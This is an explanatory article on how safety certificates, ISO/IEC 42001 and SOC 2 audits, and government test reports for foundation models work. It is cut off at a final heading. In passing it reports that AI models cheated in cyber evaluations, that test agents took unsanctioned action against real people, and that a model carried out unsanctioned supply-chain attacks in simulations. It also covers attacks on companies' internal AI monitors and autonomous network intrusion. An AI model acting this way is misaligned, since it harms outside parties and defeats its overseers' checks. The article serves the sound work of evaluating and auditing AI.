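# Safety Certificates and Security Audit Attestations for Foundation Models: How They Are Issued, When They Expire and How They Are Checked

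## What a safety certificate for an AI model says

A safety certificate for an AI model is a signed document in which an outside body states that it examined the model, or something closely connected with it, and found that it met a published set of requirements. Demand for these certificates has grown with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Other companies build many different products on these models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one of them did not train the model and cannot look inside it, so the bank wants someone else to confirm that the model is fit to use.

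Several kinds of document are now called certificates. Government institutes publish test reports. Private auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, or write SOC 2 reports on a supplier's security controls. A few firms have begun to certify AI products. These documents establish different things, though they look much alike to a newcomer. Most of the terms in them are older than AI and are easiest to learn from the example of an electric heater.

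### The vocabulary

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, requires a recognised private laboratory to approve most electrical equipment before people use it at work. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) describes how a product such as a heater gets its safety mark. The laboratory tests a sample against a published safety standard and inspects the factory to check that the production line will make heaters that match the sample. It then issues a certificate and allows the manufacturer to put the laboratory's registered mark on every unit. Its inspectors return from time to time to confirm that the heaters on the line are still identical to the tested sample. In an older article, Bernard Pasquet of OSHA distinguishes testing, which concerns one representative unit,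 from certification, which concerns all the units the factory makes.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives general definitions. *Testing* means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, such as how hot the heater's casing gets after an hour. An *audit* is broader. The auditor gathers information about a thing, which may be a product or an organisation's whole way of working, and judges objectively how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. An *attestation*, in ISO/IEC's strict sense, means issuing a statement that the thing meets its requirements. Many people use the word more loosely, for any signed statement by an assessor about what they examined and found. The looser sense suits AI better, because much AI testing produces measurements but no verdict. A *certificate* is an attestation from a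 third party that something meets a stated standard, and it usually has an expiry date.

A *third party* is a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. The maker is the first party and the customer is the second. The classification depends on who controls the audit, so ISO/IEC still class an audit as first-party if an outside consultant carries it out on the maker's behalf and under the maker's control. A developer that hires specialists to attack its own model and directs their work has therefore run a first-party test.

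The firm that audits and then issues the certificate is the *certification body*; for the heater, that is the laboratory. In *accreditation*, an authoritative body confirms that the certification body is competent and impartial. OSHA does roughly this for the laboratories. It confirms that each one is independent of manufacturers and able to test to particular named standards, and it re-evaluates them regularly. Elsewhere accreditation is often optional. ISO, which writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone, notes that a body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable.

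If somebody modifies or refurbishes a heater after approval, the approval is void, although the mark stays on the casing. This rule matters a great deal for AI because developers adjust AI models and the software around them all the time, whereas heaters seldom change once they leave the factory.

### Model, product and company

An assessor can examine an AI model, a product that runs on the model, or the company that operates them. The model is the trained system itself. The product adds settings that shape behaviour, including standing instructions, input and output filters, search sources, memory and access to tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists these settings and warns that a modest-looking change to one of them can materially alter the risk. An assessment of the company covers its staff, computers, security and how it decides what to release.

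A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. As Brundage and colleagues argue, a model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still do harm inside an agent that chains many tool calls together, while a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Electrical components raise the same difficulty. *The Difference Between a Recognition and a Listing in the Electrical Industry*, from the testing and certification organisation NSF, explains that a "recognition" covers a part, such as a power supply, while a "listing" covers a finished product. The assessor checks a recognised part only against the requirements that make sense for a part, and it still needs a full evaluation in any finished product that uses it.

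A foundation model is in the same position as the power supply. The first certificates under UL Solutions' AI safety programme were closer to listings, because they covered an AI-based energy management system for data centres and a smart-building platform rather than foundation models (UL Solutions, 2026). The company wrote the criteria itself because no established UL standard existed for such products (UL Solutions, 2025).

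A certificate for a company's risk management can be misread as a certificate for its model. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and IBM all now advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In OpenAI's case, an outside auditor examined how the company identifies and manages AI risks and found that its process met the standard. The finding was not about ChatGPT's answers. But a salesman might shorten it to "OpenAI has its AI certificate", the buyer might hear "ChatGPT has a certificate", and the buyer's board might read "ChatGPT: independently confirmed as safe", without anyone meaning to deceive. Bologa points out that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate, that Claude resists misuse or that Gemini is free from bias.

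A company could identify a weakness in a model, record it, decide to accept it and release the model, and still conform to the standard. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machinery, makes the same point about security, stating that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the system that the company deploys. Certification bodies also warn their clients about this. Bureau Veritas tells holders that management-system certification "does not certify attributes of a specific product or service", and that they must not use its mark to suggest otherwise.

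People also make the opposite mistake and read a finding about one product as a finding about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who correctly finds a developer's flagship product well controlled, while the same developer runs research models, partner previews and custom versions for customers that nobody outside has examined. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes a pair of certificates, one for the management system and one for the product, which would at least make it harder to pass one off as the other.

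### A specimen certificate

International rules already specify much of what a certificate for a company's management system must contain. The accreditation body IAS (2021) lists an expiry or renewal date, a unique code, the standard and its version, the certification body's name and address, and a scope that is not "misleading or ambiguous". For products, the definition in ERA's *Scope of certification*, a page from the EU's railway agency, requires the product, the certification scheme, and the standard and its publication date.

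Assessments of foundation models have no such standard form. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, evaluators typically worked under one-off confidential contracts. The researchers want every audit report to state its scope, what the auditors left out and why, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them.

The example certificate below combines these requirements for a single model. The issuer, developer, model and criteria are fictional. One sentence appears above the fields: "Calder 3 meets the criteria listed below."

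| Field | Entry in the invented specimen | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Northmere Certification Ltd, with the name of its accreditation body | Any way to judge whether a competent and independent body did the work |
| Holder | Calder Models Inc. | The link to a responsible company; a reseller could show the certificate as its own |
| Object and version | Calder 3 language model, release 3.1 of 4 May 2026, with its standard filters switched on | Knowledge of which model the finding concerns, since "Calder 3" may cover a dozen releases |
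| Criteria | Northmere Misuse Criteria, version 2, January 2026 | The meaning of "meets"; an easy standard looks the same as a hard one |
| Method | 4,000 test requests, plus four weeks of attack by specialists, through the public interface | The difference between a month of hostile testing and an afternoon with the developer's own papers |
| Scope and exclusions | Requests in English text for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Excluded: other languages, images, outside tools, customers' products, the company's own security | The edge of the finding; most readers will assume that it covers whatever they care about |
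| Date of the work | 1 to 26 June 2026 | The age of the evidence, which may be months older than the signature |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | A day on which to stop relying on the document and ask for a new one |
| Conditions | Void if Calder Models retrains the model, changes its filters or gives it new tools | The warning that the finding can fail long before the expiry date |
| Verification address | A QR code that opens the certificate's entry in Northmere's public register | A quick way to catch a forgery, or a certificate that the issuer has since revoked |

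Skipping the exclusions is probably the most serious mistake a hurried reader can make. Suppose the bank's assistant answers customers in Spanish and can look up their accounts. The specimen excludes both other languages and outside tools, so the bank learns almost nothing from it about its own assistant, although every entry is true. The reason for an exclusion also matters, and Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to state it. A reader should treat "we ran out of time" quite differently from "the company refused us access".

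The expiry date on a certificate can reflect billing as much as how long the evidence will last. Some certification bodies have put one-year expiry dates on certificates that belong to a three-year cycle, partly to make sure clients pay for the next audit. European Accreditation (2026) ruled in March 2026 that this breaks the international rule, which ties the expiry date to the cycle.

ISO/IEC note that the assurance a complete certificate provides is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. A bank that wants compensation when a certified model misbehaves therefore needs a contract that promises it.

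### Limited and reasonable assurance

The specimen has no entry for how sure the issuer is. Accountants grade this under ISAE 3000 (Revised), a standard for assurance work on subjects other than financial statements. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, explains the two grades.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then writes that "in our opinion" the company's statement is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner plans from the same view of the risks and of how large an error would matter, but runs fewer or different tests or draws smaller samples, which leaves a greater chance of missing an error. The practitioner then writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the statement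 is materially wrong. Neither provides absolute assurance, because some risk of a wrong conclusion always remains.

Limited assurance varies in strength and tends to be weaker for new subjects. An auditor reviewing a listed company's half-year accounts may do little more than ask questions and compare figures. ICAEW explains that this is defensible because the same auditor knows the company from its last full audit and double-entry bookkeeping provides cross-checks. A carbon footprint that one employee worked out on a spreadsheet has neither safeguard. Assurance of an AI model's safety is more like the carbon footprint case, because the methods are new and there is no long run of past figures for comparison.

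A model that passes every test request may still fail in use. Suppose Calder 3 refused all 4,000 test requests. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^4000, which stays above 5 per cent for every *p* up to about 0.00075. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, then, the test cannot exclude a failure rate of about one in 1,300 requests. If the public sent a million requests of this kind a day, as many as 750 could get through. Even this estimate assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of real ones, but an attacker keeps rewording a request until a version works.

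Brundage and colleagues expect lighter audits to catch some honest mistakes but to catch deliberate deception by a company much less often. They propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which kind of audit was done.

### Who asks for these documents

Corporate buyers are the first to ask for a safety certificate, because a shared assessment spares each of them from investigating the model alone. It may also help them if a customer sues. Nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying a foundation model, and a buyer can cite its reliance on a recognised independent assessment as evidence of care.

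Insurers want comparable facts about risks they find hard to price, and some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies because of this difficulty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that insurers may require independent evaluation as a condition of AI liability cover. It also distinguishes a management-system certificate, which is evidence of how a company governs its systems, from an ISAE 3000 engagement, which covers how one particular system behaves. An insurer covering a single AI agent would presumably want the ISAE 3000 engagement. Regulators also use conformity documents. In the EU, as Bologa explains, a company that follows a formally recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act.

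All of these readers could consult developers' own publications for free, but Brundage and colleagues give several reasons why that does not satisfy them. Published results rarely include the exact test conditions or enough detail to judge whether the result holds in other settings, and an outsider cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of how a model might help build a biological weapon, or of how its safeguards work, would be useful to people who want to cause harm. Developers also run some models only inside the company, or supply versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and the public cannot test those. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor see the confidential material and publish a summary of the conclusions.

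Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that carry out assessments or sell insurance based on them, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in demand for assessments. The paper does acknowledge that tests by outsiders with ordinary access have value, and that a deeper audit is not always worth the cost. A shop that uses a model to draft product descriptions can probably manage with the published results.

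## Test reports from government institutes and independent evaluators

Government institutes carry out some of the most demanding outside tests of foundation models, but they do not certify the models they test. The best funded is probably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. Its staff studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in about two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Department of Commerce. The US government recently renamed it CAISSI, whose last letters stand for "superintelligence", but the older name is still more familiar.

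### How the institutes test a model

An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI through voluntary collaborations. In December 2025 it announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft to test high-risk abilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that when evaluators rely on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

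AISI can test a model without the developer's permission if the developer has released its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. In 2026 it measured the hacking ability of the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

Most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer. According to Brundage and colleagues, a small number of government tests have also covered internal documents and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI also runs its cybersecurity tests without the developer's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In an account of one such test, AISI explained that it does this to find the most a model can do, and that the model is not sold in that state. It tests safeguards separately, and in February 2026 it published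 an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems. Readers therefore have to check whether a report covers what a model can do or how hard it is to make the public version do it.

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to improve the security of their models, so the developers evidently receive findings they can act on. This is good for safety, but a published report may therefore describe a model the developer has already changed. The report can also come out after the developer's own. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, and AISI published its report on the model's hacking ability on 1 December.

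AISI has been open about problems with its own tests. In July 2026 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access, as was standard in such tests.

None of this work ends in a certificate. AISI's posts from February 2024 to October 2026 cover model evaluations, joint exercises with other countries, software tools, incident reports and agreements with developers. They include no certificate, pass mark, expiry date or register of approved models. CAISI appears never to have issued anything of the kind either. Its work with AISI has produced evaluations, starting with those of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, when both institutes had other names.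 A developer's claim that a model was "tested by AISI" may well be true, but a buyer can't tell from it how the test went.

### Zero Energy: a worked example

AISI's most recent major report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), concerns a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

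GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

AISI calls this "solving" the range. The test measures how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, so success indicates greater risk. A buyer told that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed the British government's hardest cybersecurity test might well conclude, wrongly, that the model is secure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI takes the result as support for OpenAI's own rating of the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk scale.

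The result also depends on many conditions. The table lists the main ones, mostly as Help Net Security and Thesis9 report them, along with the mistake a reader could make by overlooking each.

| Condition of the test | What a reader might wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off | The public version will do the same for anyone who asks |
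| AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access | The tested system and the one on sale are identical |
| The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, watched it or responded | The model can avoid detection or keep its access in a defended company |
| A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials | The models broke in from outside |
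| Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the security updates dated from before September 2026 | The network had every current defence |
| The goal was narrow: administrator control of the research part of the network | The model showed that it could cause damage or hold on to control |
| The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | The network resembled a typical company's |
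| Internet access was off, and no human steered the models | The result marks the limit of what the models can do |

The missing defenders and the head start probably made the task easier than a real attack. A human operator or a bigger budget might have improved the models' results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". The small network made the task harder by offering fewer ways in, but easier by being simpler to navigate. AISI plans to separate two of these effects in the next version by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

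Readers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as warning that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

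News reports omitted or misstated some of these details. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives the time of the fastest run in its headline and the median, about 15 hours, in the text. It mentions the missing safeguards but not the set-up error or the absence of defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains the set-up error clearly but describes Zero Energy as an attack on "a small, weakly defended company network". AISI had used those words for an easier range called The Last Ones. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was careful to put the warning about safeguards in both the introduction to its blog post and the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

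Twelve successes in 12 runs do not establish the exact success rate. By the same calculation used for the specimen certificate's 4,000 test requests, the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a model that fails one time in five. This uncertainty hardly affects the assessment of danger, because an attacker can try again and the median run cost $168.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than its successes, which prove that it has an ability. AISI noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting, so a failure may show only that the testers did not bring the ability out. This makes it difficult to certify models as safe, because a certificate would have to rest largely on testers' failed attempts to get a model to do something harmful.

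### The voluntary review in the United States

In the summer of 2026, the US government created a new channel for testing unreleased models under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the order is a scaled-back version of a draft Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

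Developers who take part in the voluntary review give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks as part of the arrangement, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. Developers therefore don't receive a licence by completing the review or break any rule by declining it.

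Thirty days is short for the most demanding tests. The median GPT-6 Astra run in Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 such runs in sequence would take about three weeks. Testers can run several at once, but they would have little time to repeat the work if they found a set-up error near the end. A tighter limit on computing power would save time, but AISI has found that such limits change the ability it measures.

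The order also required a framework for the reviews by 1 August. Semafor reported that officials finished it on time and prepared to brief developers on it, but declined to comment on whether they would publish it. The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it appears not to have been published by early December.

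On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than two dozen other organisations asked the president to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might withhold parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process operates. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. They also wrote that early access carries the power to deny or restrict public access to a model. The order creates no such power, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework does.

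Because of the secrecy, participation in the review gives a customer almost no useful evidence. Suppose the developer of Calder 3, the fictional model in the specimen certificate, announced that the model had completed the federal review. The customer would not know which tests the government had run, what it had left out or whether Calder 3 had done well. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which gives some idea of its content but cannot replace published criteria.

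CAISI has also become less informative. According to an Associated Press story from November 2026, published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the government will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

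### Independent evaluators and system cards

Private organisations also publish outside tests. Brundage and colleagues found that these concentrate on what models can do and, increasingly, on how they tend to behave, for example whether they deceive people. Apollo Research is best known for tests of deception. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has also published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Such a review can find gaps in a developer's argument that no benchmark would expose, although it depends heavily on what the company chooses to show.

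Evaluators' reports usually give scores, with an earlier model for comparison. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security evaluator Irregular, describes three sets of hacking tasks that Irregular ran in cooperation with OpenAI. On one of them, FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy. Its success rates on FrontierCyber and Zero Energy are not comparable, and neither means much to a reader who does not know how hard the tasks were.

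Many customers will learn about outside testing only from a system card, the long safety document a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training, on OpenAI's own use of the models, on the models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and on safeguards. It also has a change log, so anyone who quotes the card should note the date of the version they read. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) comments on the card chapter by chapter, skipping the parts that looked as expected.

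The developer writes the card and decides how much to say about outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that these descriptions vary widely, and that some developers mention evaluators only in general terms or do not name them. A statement that "external experts" tested a model is therefore weak evidence, because a reader cannot look up who they were or ask them what they did.

A developer and an outside evaluator can also reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains (the outside code on which other programs depend) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings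 may be correct, because the tests differed and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. Still, a customer who read only the overview would have missed an important risk.

### AI Assurance Levels

The table lists the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. The costs are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
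|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ordinary queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
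| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; safety documents, decision records, samples of logs; staff interviews | The auditors repeated the company's own ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; hidden training runs; long-running or sophisticated deception | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |
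| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Hardware checks and secure logs confirm that the company keeps to agreed limits, even if it tries to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The conclusion at AAL-1 resembles accountants' limited assurance, in which the auditor reports only that no problem came to their attention. The auditors largely take the company's word for what they cannot see, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, which lets them catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. Only the two highest levels are meant to deal with a company that is lying. The researchers took the idea for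 AAL-4 from arms-control treaty verification, and think a US-China safety agreement might one day need it.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level in current practice. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples, and three of the paper's authors work at METR. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it. They put AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 at best. Cost is an obstacle for public bodies. At $1 million per audit, CAISI's entire annual budget would cover about ten AAL-2 audits.

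A buyer who sees "AAL-2" in a security document should check what the abbreviation means. In digital identity, AAL stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, which concerns how a user logs in. An earlier author also used "AI Assurance Level" in a quite different sense.

Some later work has gone beyond testing models. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that leading AI companies use to watch their own systems. This work examines a company's controls from the inside, which a typical AAL-1 engagement does not do. To reach AAL-2, auditors would also have to interview staff, read decision records and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other signatories of a White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by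 31 December 2026. These auditors may do the next work of this kind, and their assurance level will depend on how much the companies let them see.

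## Company-wide audits: ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

An AI company that advertises outside audits usually means an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or both. Anthropic, for example, lists both for its commercial products. In each case, auditors examine the company by reading its policies, questioning its staff and checking its records. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, while the SOC 2 report covers how it runs and protects its information systems. Many companies that have nothing to do with AI also have SOC 2 reports.

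### What an AI management system is

An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation controls its work with AI. This is roughly the definition in ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 42006. The system is not software. At Calder Models, the fictional developer of the specimen certificate, it would include the policy on forbidden uses, the manager who can stop a release, the form staff use to assess a new model's effects on people, the complaints log and the meetings where executives review all of this.

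ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. According to CEPA, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. An annex lists 38 controls (specific safeguards or procedures). According to *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, a page from the American audit firm Linford & Company, the controls cover, among other things, the company's AI policies, resources and data, its assessments of how AI systems affect people, the life cycle of those systems, and its dealings with suppliers.

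A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it has adopted and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to name the version of this statement on which the certification is based. The certificate does not show which controls the company left out, so a buyer has to ask for the statement.

None of the controls sets a minimum standard for a model's behavior. The company chooses its own test criteria, and the auditor checks that it applied them. At Calder Models, the auditor might ask for Calder 3's impact assessment, check that someone with authority signed it before the release date and follow up on the actions it called for. The auditor would not need to prompt Calder 3. Two developers can therefore hold the same certificate even if one's model gives dangerous advice far more often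 than the other's.

A model's bad behaviour can still count indirectly against the company. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. If Calder 3 had given a customer dangerous medical advice, the auditors would ask why the impact assessment missed the risk, or who knew of it and what they did. The company could fail the audit if the answers showed poor management, but not for the advice itself.

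### From application to renewal

The table shows one full cycle for Calder Models. The dates are invented, and most of the steps come from Linford & Company's page.

| Step | Date in the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 12 January 2026 | Calder Models describes its sites, staff, AI systems and suppliers. The certification body checks that it has no conflict of interest, works out how much auditor time the job needs, quotes a price and signs a contract |
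| Stage 1 audit | 2–3 March 2026 | Auditors read the documents and judge the design of the system. They confirm that Calder Models has already audited itself, held management reviews and assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems |
| Stage 2 audit | 11–15 May 2026 | Auditors visit, or meet staff by video, and test whether people do what the documents prescribe on matters such as data quality, incidents and AI components from suppliers |
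| Decision | 10 June 2026 | The certification body reviews the audit report, then grants the certificate or refuses it and explains why |
| Certificate | 10 June 2026 to 9 June 2029 | The three-year cycle begins |
| First surveillance audit | By 10 June 2027 | Auditors return for a shorter check |
| Second surveillance audit | By June 2028 | The same again |
| Recertification | Spring 2029 | Auditors examine the whole system afresh, and a new three-year cycle begins if the company passes |

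Stage 1 keeps out companies that have only just written their policies. Calder Models could buy template documents in a week, but it could not show an internal audit, a management review and a completed impact assessment until it had run its management system for a while.

Auditors grade each fault they find as major or minor. If a fault is serious enough to be a *major nonconformity*, the company must correct it and the certification body must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, the company needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. The people who decide whether to issue the certificate must not have carried out the audit, so that they can catch an auditor who was careless or too close to the client.

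Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system. Auditors review changes, complaints, the company's internal audits and whether it has dealt with earlier faults, and they sample the rest. If Calder Models released a new model on 1 July 2026, customers could use it for more than eleven months before an auditor came back, and the auditor might then sample another model's records.

### The accreditation chain

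An accredited certificate relies on two assessments, one of the company and one of the body that certifies it. Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, an American certification body that assessed how the company manages AI. Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), which assesses the competence and impartiality of certification bodies in the United States.

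Other countries have their own accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands, and international agreements allow them to recognise one another's work. CEPA reports that UKAS accredited its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), only in January 2026, about two years after the standard came out. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI also holds accreditation from RvA and ANAB, and more than 100 organisations are working with it towards certificates.

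A certification body may want several accreditations because its clients sell in several countries, and a British buyer may recognise UKAS but not ANAB. The extra accreditations do not in themselves make the audit more thorough, since the same auditors ask the same questions.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

All bodies that certify management systems, such as those for quality or security, follow a general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for those that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it as their checklist. Its main additions concern who may do the audit and what else the certification body may sell to the client.

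Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Each also needs 24 hours of training and, within the past five years, at least ten audit days or three full audits of management systems. The team leader needs more, including experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done that many when the rules appeared, so audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, can count instead until the end of 2027.

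One year of AI experience is not much for judging a company that trains frontier models. The rules partly make up for this by setting requirements for the audit team as a whole. Between them, its members must understand machine learning, bias, data quality, the relevant law and the client's branch of AI. The certification body may bring in outside technical experts, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it from outsourcing an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to another firm.

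ISO's independence rules bar a certification body from advising its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits. The body may not get around this ban by calling an internal audit an "inspection" or "assessment". Auditors can point out where a client could improve but may not recommend a particular solution. These rules do not remove the most basic conflict of interest, which is that the client chooses and pays the certification body.

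ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ask before the audit whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. If the body decides it cannot audit properly without the material, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise the audit goes ahead, and the rules on what a certificate must contain do not require the body to tell readers what its auditors did not see. This is a real weakness for foundation models, because AI developers have a lot of material they would rather not show.

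Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services, so a warning like the one Bureau Veritas gives its clients now appears on the certificate itself. Certification bodies must also carry insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover, to cover harm that results when a client breaches its organisational duties under the standard. ISO notes that this is not product liability cover, so a bank that loses money because of a certified developer's model should not expect the auditor's insurer to pay.

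### Anthropic's certificate

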